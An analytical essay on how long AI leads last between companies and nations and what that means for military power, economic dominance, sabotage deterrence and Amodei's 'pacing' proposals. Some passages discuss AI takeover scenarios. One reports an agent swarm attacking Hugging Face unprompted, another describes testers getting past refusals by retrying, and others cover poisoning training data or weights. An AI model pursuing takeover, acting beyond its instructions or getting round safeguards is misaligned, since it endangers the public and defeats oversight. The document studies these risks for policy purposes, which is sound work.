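Whoever steals the leader's model weights can use the same AI to speed up their own research. In *AI 2027*, stealing OpenBrain's model Agent-1 would speed up China's research by almost 50%. But Chinese intelligence expects to succeed perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security, so China's leadership has to decide whether to steal now or wait for a better model.

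After a theft, the gap starts to grow again if the thief has fewer chips to run the stolen model on. At ten times today's pace, a leader whose research is twice as fast as the follower's would be 8 points ahead again within six weeks. The follower would need to steal regularly or use the stolen model for something decisive straight away. Theft therefore seriously threatens a lead when it happens, but it is a much less reliable way to stay level.

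### Holding models back

A company that keeps its best model to itself stops rivals from distilling it or using it in their own research. Kokotajlo thought a leader could do without the revenue from releasing its best model for about five years, since at the time he wrote, DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year.

Christiano disagreed, arguing that a company that refuses to sell its technology will fall behind those that sell theirs and spend the proceeds on developing more. It would fall behind sooner in a faster-growing economy, because an investor rich enough to fund the leader one year could be relatively poor three years later.

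By the catch-up formula, a company that lost half its computation by giving up sales would lose roughly three to four months of its lead, assuming that the computation needed for a given capability falls 10- to 15-fold a year. Keeping its models private would also stop distillation, which might gain it three to six months over Chinese developers. At today's pace of research, the two effects roughly cancel out against Chinese developers, and the company would probably lose ground to American rivals. That balance would change if research inside the company sped up several times over, because each month of secrecy would then protect much more progress.

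AI companies also fund most of their spending with outside investment, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so a company could keep going without sales for as long as its investors believed in the eventual reward. A government could fund a secret project even more easily, by taxing an economy that was growing on public AI technology, and the project would then grow along with everyone else. Christiano, whose doubts were about companies, told Kokotajlo that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead and eventually win a war easily.

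A developer could also sell one model while keeping a better one to itself. Anthropic's Mythos was apparently finished almost four months before the public could use a model of its class. If progress were ten times faster, a delay of that length would cover more than three years of progress at today's pace. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain sells one model while a better one, Agent-1, works on its research, and it releases Agent-1 only after several competitors have matched the older model. Just before that release, OpenBrain would appear to have no lead on public benchmarks.

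## Whether a lead in capability gives power over rivals

A developer could be years ahead on every benchmark and still control nobody. Premise 3 of the argument for a multipolar outcome is that a small lead in capability doesn't give the leader control over its rivals. To turn a better model into a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), the leader needs:

1. enough computation to run the model at scale
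2. weapons or industries that the model can improve before rivals catch up
3. rivals that can't deter it, copy it or combine against it
4. enough confidence in success to act

The United States is closest to meeting the first condition. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and runs in 10,000 copies, the equivalent of a million people. A rival that stole the model but had a sixteenth of the chips could run only 625 copies. According to the Federal Reserve's 2025 figures, all other countries together had about a third as much high-end AI computing capacity as the US. No single company has an advantage close to that size. The dispute is mostly about the other three conditions.

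### The Gulf War argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a modest lead would be enough to give power over rivals, using the Gulf War of 1991 as his main example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in sandstorms.

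Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years, but a lead of seven months would equal only about six years. For seven months to match the coalition's lead, progress would have to run at 34 to 51 times the normal pace. Aschenbrenner still thinks a lead of months could be decisive in a very rapid takeoff, because the leader might have superhuman hackers while its rivals had only human-level AI.

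However, the coalition's lead was in equipment its armies already owned and had trained with. A state that designed a better tank seven months before its rival would gain nothing in battle until factories had built thousands. Cyberweapons don't need factories, so they are the most plausible way for a lead of months to matter. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter the coalition. And even a one-sided victory didn't give the coalition control of Iraq, where Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

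### Sotala's lower threshold

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, calls the few abilities that would be enough for a takeover "crucial capabilities". His candidates are cyberwarfare, biological warfare and social manipulation. He also defines a major strategic advantage as enough technology and other advantages to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning at least 10 million deaths. A world without a DSA could therefore still be very dangerous. This lower threshold doesn't refute premise 3, though, because an actor could meet it without being able to control anyone.

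Close competition might even make an attack more likely. Suppose a project's chance of a successful takeover is 20% today and would be 60% in a year, but there is a 75% chance that a rival will strike first in the meantime. Waiting would reduce its chance to 0.25 × 60%, or 15%, so a project that cared only about winning would act now despite the poor odds. Sotala is writing about AI systems with goals of their own. Governments have more to lose from a failed attempt and can usually accept a stalemate.

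In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says that defenders have to stop every attack because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Schneier adds that society still mostly wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it. An attacker that wants to rule afterwards also has to spare whatever it depends on. For example, an AI system that needs electricity from power stations run by people couldn't kill those people without losing its power supply.

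Sotala argues more broadly that there are many possible routes to catastrophe. If the four conditions above were independent and each had an even chance of holding, all four would hold about 6% of the time. But with five independent routes that each had a 6% chance, at least one would succeed more than a quarter of the time. The real figure should be lower, because the routes share obstacles. For anyone who wants to dominate a major power, the biggest shared obstacle is nuclear weapons.

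### Nuclear forces that survive a first strike

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome their nuclear forces, and would have complete control. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, but countries with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally would be vulnerable to a state with subnuclear dominance.

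Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours why they doubt that AI will easily give anyone a strategic monopoly. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. An attacker could remove it by destroying every weapon at once, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles that survive.

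Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker has to destroy every submarine. If the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 10 submarines at sea, and the chances are independent, it has only a 60% chance of destroying all 10. With 100 mobile launchers on land, even a 99% chance of destroying each gives only a 37% chance of destroying them all.

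The chances wouldn't be independent, since a new sensor that could find one submarine might find the others too. But the attacker can't test its plan on the real target, so it can't be sure whether its chance per submarine is 95% or 60%. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons, and launch hundreds or thousands of warheads on that basis.

History also casts doubt on whether superior technology brings control. The United States didn't use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate it. The US later lost to a much weaker opponent in Vietnam. Winter-Levy also points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the US has little power over Russia on matters that Russia considers vital.

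Winter-Levy accepts that a fast takeoff could create dangerous periods if AI improved faster than other states could adapt. Many countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI, such as decoys, faster launch vehicles and netting over roads. But a state has to know that it needs them. It would notice a rival filling the ocean with sensors, but it might not notice that the rival had become much better at analysing its existing satellite images.

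### Whether AI could make a first strike affordable

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cost is the main obstacle to a disarming strike, and that AI could make one affordable. It uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of neutralising a weapon with the cost of adding one. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for far less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender can easily keep up.

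The leader could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites could look for the wakes of submarines, other satellites could search with lasers to a depth of about 200 metres, and underwater drones could follow any submarines the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down missiles that survived a first strike. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, and Pimpale thinks this could cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would make leaders less reluctant to order one.

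Pimpale's example assumes that the interceptor's price falls 100-fold, but he expects military hardware to become only about 10 times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. Even that is ambitious, because research, development and administration account for 49% to 70% of spending at the two launch companies he examines. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest would have to come from cheaper production and parts.

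A short lead would also limit the benefit. If the follower gets similar AI seven months later and its missiles become 10 times cheaper too, each costs $100,000 and the old cost ratio of ten to one returns. The leader would have to finish its satellites and interceptors before then, and its rival could see the launches. Pimpale's scenario therefore needs an AI lead of years, or a takeoff so fast that a lead of months gives the same advantage as a lead of years would otherwise. Even before the leader's defense was ready, rivals that expected to lose their deterrent might build more warheads or prepare to launch at the first warning, and either response would make an accidental war more likely.

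### Sabotage of a leading project

Rivals could also stop the leader before it finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that any state bidding for a strategic monopoly would face sabotage, and that this threat would deter states from trying. A rival could start by spying, then secretly corrupt training data or model weights. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building.

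Protecting a project from all this would be very hard. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The project would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. The leader would also have to deter every capable rival, since a single successful saboteur would be enough to disrupt the project.

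Sabotage is more effective against a leader whose lead is short. An attack that sets the leader back seven months would erase a seven-month lead but only a small part of a five-year one. However, the leader can also sabotage its followers, and may have better tools for doing so.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence of this kind but says it would only slow AI development, not stop it permanently. The Stuxnet computer worm, the best-known precedent, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran continued to enrich uranium. The paper also warns of military escalation, because if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and that would be dangerously unstable.

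Deterrence by sabotage also requires rivals to know when to act. From the outside, a data centre that automates AI research may look much like one that serves customers, and a company can hide its best model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report violations without revealing secrets. Their claim that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers seems too strong. They mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never did so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A state might be just as reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres.

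### Decisive economic advantage

Nuclear weapons and sabotage are much less useful against a rival that simply grows richer. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, models this possibility in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. A decisive economic advantage (DEA) exists when feedback in the economy widens an early lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can do any work that people can. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it and in their hardware. All gaps are natural logarithms of ratios, so 0.7 means about twofold and 4.6 means a hundredfold. With capital's share of income set at 0.3,

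income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

Three kinds of feedback can make the gaps grow. Deployment produces data and experience that improve the technology, with strength β. Better technology leads to more deployment, with strength ρ. Income pays for hardware, with strength μ, and more hardware allows more deployment when chips are scarce. Working against all this, followers copy and invest. Let a, b and c be the yearly rates at which the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware would close if there were no such feedback. A lead then compounds in any of these cases:

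| Route | Condition |
|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | a is negative, so a technology gap makes itself wider |
| Deployment flywheel, with plentiful chips | β × ρ > a × b |
| Hardware moat, with scarce chips | β × μ > a × (c − μ) |

If the technology and deployment gaps each close at a rate of 0.2 a year, for example, the flywheel works when β × ρ is above 0.04. Nobody has measured β or ρ for AI of this kind, so Sytsma let each vary from 0 to 1. He ran 4,000 simulations with different values, and gave the leader a head start of between three months and two years. These are the results after 20 years when investment responds quickly to differences in productivity:

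| Head start | Gap closes | Gap widens, but income gap stays under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

In Sytsma's model, a longer head start makes the eventual gap larger but hardly affects whether the gap grows. If the model is right, short leads offer little protection against a growing gap. However, this result depends on the model's linear equations, which make the feedback either amplify every lead or shrink every lead, whatever its size. Real followers might keep up when the lead is small and fall further behind when it is large.

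The percentages also shouldn't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew the technology gap's own yearly growth rate evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so five-eighths of the simulations had a positive rate, meaning an intelligence explosion, from the start. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had one. Another 80 runs got there through the hardware moat. Only two did so through the flywheel, because growing deployment soon ran into a shortage of chips. Sytsma presents the results as a map of what could happen, not a forecast.

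How much a follower can do about a widening gap depends heavily on what is causing it. Sytsma tested a determined effort to slow the leader's research and hardware growth, starting when the leader's income was five times the follower's. This prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the runs with one. Acting early generally worked better than acting forcefully later.

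With a 100-fold income gap, a leader that invested 10% of its income in hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income each year. But Sytsma says that a DEA isn't the power to coerce anyone. A poor follower with submarines could still deter a rich leader, as Russia deters the United States. The leader's wealth would matter more if it could eventually pay for the kind of disarming strike that Pimpale describes. The model also treats each bloc as a unit, so a DEA for the United States wouldn't put any one American company in control.

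### Revenue and computation in 2025 and 2026

Sytsma discusses DeepSeek-R1 in a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. R1 brought China closer to the frontier through efficiency, but it didn't narrow the gap in infrastructure and didn't necessarily close the gap in deployment. R1 is evidence that the model's parameter *a* is positive, meaning that technology gaps tend to close. This makes an immediate intelligence explosion look less likely, but it provides almost no evidence about how quickly the hardware gap would close.

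Those economic gaps are far larger than a lag of about six months in benchmark scores suggests. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Chinese companies also find it hard to make money from models that anyone can download for free.

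But a DEA requires the gap to be widening by itself, not just to be large. Investment is a useful check on this. Goldman Sachs projects that American investment will be 7.5 times China's in 2026. At that ratio, if a dollar bought the same computation in both countries, the 16-fold American advantage in computing power would shrink as new chips replaced old ones. It would grow only if export controls and poorer chips meant that a Chinese company got less than about 47 cents' worth of computation for each dollar. That is possible, but nobody has established it.

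The result for the hardware-moat condition is similarly mixed. The projected American investment of $764 billion is roughly 2.5% of US gross domestic product. Sytsma's range for μ corresponds to investment of 0.3% to 10%, so μ would be about 0.025. If the technology gap closes at a rate of 0.15 a year and the hardware gap at 0.2, the condition is met only if β is above 1.05, which is outside his range. If investment rose to a wartime level of 10% of GDP, β would only need to be above 0.15, so the condition could be met.

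The loop in which AI income pays for more hardware has not fully formed either. Much of the American spending comes from outside investors and from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can draw on older businesses too. Two signs of the loop forming would be American AI revenue that covered the cost of the next generation of data centres, and a ratio of American to Chinese computing power that kept rising even without new export controls.

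None of this would necessarily affect benchmark lead times. Chinese models could stay six months behind for a decade while the revenue gap grew from tenfold to a hundredfold. China could also gain an economic lead even if the best models remained American. Sytsma points to its record of building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale.

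## What short leads mean for racing and for slowing down

Short leads make AI development more dangerous in two ways, even if no developer or state ever gains control over the others. A dangerous ability that appears in one company's closed model reaches other developers within months, so the company's safeguards limit access to it only until then. Close competitors also have less time for safety work, because they can lose the lead by delaying a few weeks.

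### How dangerous capabilities spread

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. UK AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, and the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

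UK AISI treats the four to seven months by which open-weight models lag closed ones in cyber capabilities as preparation time for defenders. Suppose a software company gets access to a new closed model on launch day and needs five months to find and repair the flaws the model can exploit. With a seven-month lag, the company finishes two months before attackers can download a similar model, but with a four-month lag it finishes a month after they can. A developer can give defenders more time by giving them access before anyone else.

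The same delay applies to the capabilities people fear in the best American model. 80,000 Hours expects a Chinese equivalent about six months later. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei feared that a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. If he was right and the cyber lag holds, an open-weight model able to do the same would arrive 10 to 19 months after his warning, regardless of the first developer's precautions.

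### The racing model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model of teams that compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ (mu).
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
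4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others pick.

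Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the next by Δ (delta). If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can win only by lowering its own to just under s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It has no reason to cut its precautions as long as

s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

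The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ ÷ e, or at 1 if its lead is larger than e.

Suppose, for illustration, that a team could save 12 months by skipping every precaution. A seven-month lead is then a Δ of 7 ÷ 12, or about 0.58.

| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro over Anthropic) | 88% | 75% |
| 3.5 months (upper limit for the fastest American rival since o1) | 71% | 42% |
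| 7 months (average over Chinese models) | 42% | 0% |
| 11 months (upper estimate for finished American models) | 8% | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. The next table applies their formulas with μ = 2, which means differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
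|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and so, in most cases, do more teams. The surprising result is that information does too, because teams that know the race is close cut their precautions. Developers can see from benchmarks how close they are, which puts them nearer to the last column. (The ranking of the last two columns can reverse. If enmity is low and skill counts for little, it is safer for every team to know all the capabilities than to know only its own.)

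Short leads make Δ smaller, which lowers Δ ÷ e and raises the risk. But if runners-up catch up within months and nobody gains control, coming second does little harm, so e should be small too. With an enmity of 0.25, even a lead of 3.5 months would allow complete safety. Much therefore depends on what competitors believe winning would bring. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump, via Reuters, as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this will race as if enmity were high, even if the belief is false.

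In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice a careless follower could cause one months after a careful leader had finished. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a developer down. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, so a more careful developer might not have been slower.

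### Amodei's argument for pacing

In January 2026, Amodei said at Davos that AI developers couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). By September, he thought they had to slow down, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to.

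He uses "pacing" to mean improving models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sees pacing as more promising than a pause, but complains that nobody has worked out what it would involve.

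For Amodei, the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. If they slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. Suppose the leader works at a fraction f of its former speed for T months, while the follower keeps its pace. The leader stays ahead only if

(1 − f) × T < lead time

A seven-month lead would therefore last 14 months at half speed, or seven months if the leader stopped completely. Either way, the leader could lose a total of seven months before its rival caught up. That is well short of a year or two, so Amodei wants to widen the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists how he would do it: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation.

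Acting alone, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also bars any new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the competitive disadvantage. Anthropic needed only a month and a half to match GPT-5.5 Pro, so six weeks can be almost an entire lead, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

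The safety benefit may be much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but the delay would still be tiny.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is less bleak about competition than the racing model. It describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that attracts staff through its safety practices pushes others to copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race to superintelligence by trying to lead it. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let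 evaluators in, which supports Amodei. But Zvi adds that neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has.

### Qian's reply

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei writes that the lead should be "as large as possible", but a government can never show that it has met that requirement. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

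Qian thinks fear does more than measurement to keep the demand alive. Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet people keep saying that China is catching up, and they point to advantages other than model quality:

- China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but its AI companies are short of advanced chips and memory, which extra power can't replace.
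- Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- China is said to have more data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and developers in both countries train on largely the same internet.

This is good evidence that China won't suddenly leap ahead during a slowdown of a few months. It is weaker evidence that the present lead is large enough, because a steady lag of seven months makes Amodei's allowance so small. His argument does imply a threshold for the lead, which must be at least as long as the delay that safety work needs. Qian's criticism still applies because nobody has measured that delay, and "a year or two" is Amodei's guess.

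Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, also asks which capabilities the lead should cover and how China would react if the US gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about sabotage, China might attack the leading project, and a policy meant to allow more time for safety would have caused a conflict.

### Whether followers would slow down too

Amodei's limit assumes that China would keep its pace if the US slowed down. ChinaTalk argues that China would slow down too, because Chinese developers are like cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

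A small change to the formula shows how much this could matter. If a share q of the follower's pace depends on the leader's, then

total delay the leader can afford = lead time ÷ (1 − q)

With a seven-month lead, the allowance is seven months if q is zero, 14 months if q is one-half and 28 months if q is three-quarters. Nobody has measured q. It would also fall as the follower got closer, because there would be less left to copy, and the follower could keep learning from models that were already public.

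How the leader slows down also matters. ChinaTalk considers limits on computation or on automated research, which would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. By the catch-up formula, a company that gives up half its computation loses only three to four months. ChinaTalk also considers longer safety testing before release. If American companies held every new model back for six more months, Chinese developers would wait six more months to learn from it, and the real gap might even grow. But the American companies would keep improving their models internally, so the delay wouldn't slow the frontier.

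According to 80,000 Hours, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027. China wouldn't lose those chips just because American companies slowed their research. The US government would have to restrict them, and if it didn't, chips that American developers no longer needed could end up in China.

Parrack thinks the real American advantage is having nine times as much computing power as China, so the lead in months is the wrong thing to protect. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one, which Parrack estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability (roughly the square root of 3.5). The American laboratory could therefore give up part of its lead for safety and later win it back. This works only while China's computing power is divided among several companies. If China pooled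 it and the US didn't, the 3.5-fold advantage would shrink or disappear.

### How long the lead would have to be

Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model can help develop its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. The table compares the waiting period with more ambitious plans.

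| Proposal | Delay | Lead needed if China keeps its pace | Lead needed if half of China's pace depends on the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 2 to 5 months | 2 to 5 months | 1 to 2.5 months |
| Amodei's hope | 1 to 2 years | 12 to 24 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Lifland's view of what safety requires | Many years | Many years | Half as many years |

The measured lead of about seven months, or eight to 11 for finished models, is longer than the waiting period of two to five months. Some people think the US can't risk any delay, such as Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, who said that "every month counts" with a lead of six to nine months. To rule out the waiting period, they would have to show that the months themselves are valuable, not just that the lead is short. A single company that waited alone could lose its lead, because its American rivals are at most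 three and a half months behind. This is a good reason for a law that binds all of them.

No published estimate of the lead comes close to what Lifland thinks is necessary. Lifland concludes that the US should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. The current lead is too short for what Amodei hopes if China keeps its pace, but it might be long enough if China slows down. Benchmark scores can't settle which would happen, because they come from a period when nobody slowed down.

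A government that did slow down would also need to track its remaining lead. Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, and a slowdown would make the usual measure, the lag in months, misleading. Suppose the American pace falls from 14 ECI points a year to 7, while China stays at 14 and starts seven months behind. After seven months, the score gap has shrunk from 8 points to 4. But the lag is still seven months, because Chinese models have only just reached the level American ones had when the slowdown began. The lag starts to fall only then, and it reaches zero seven months later.
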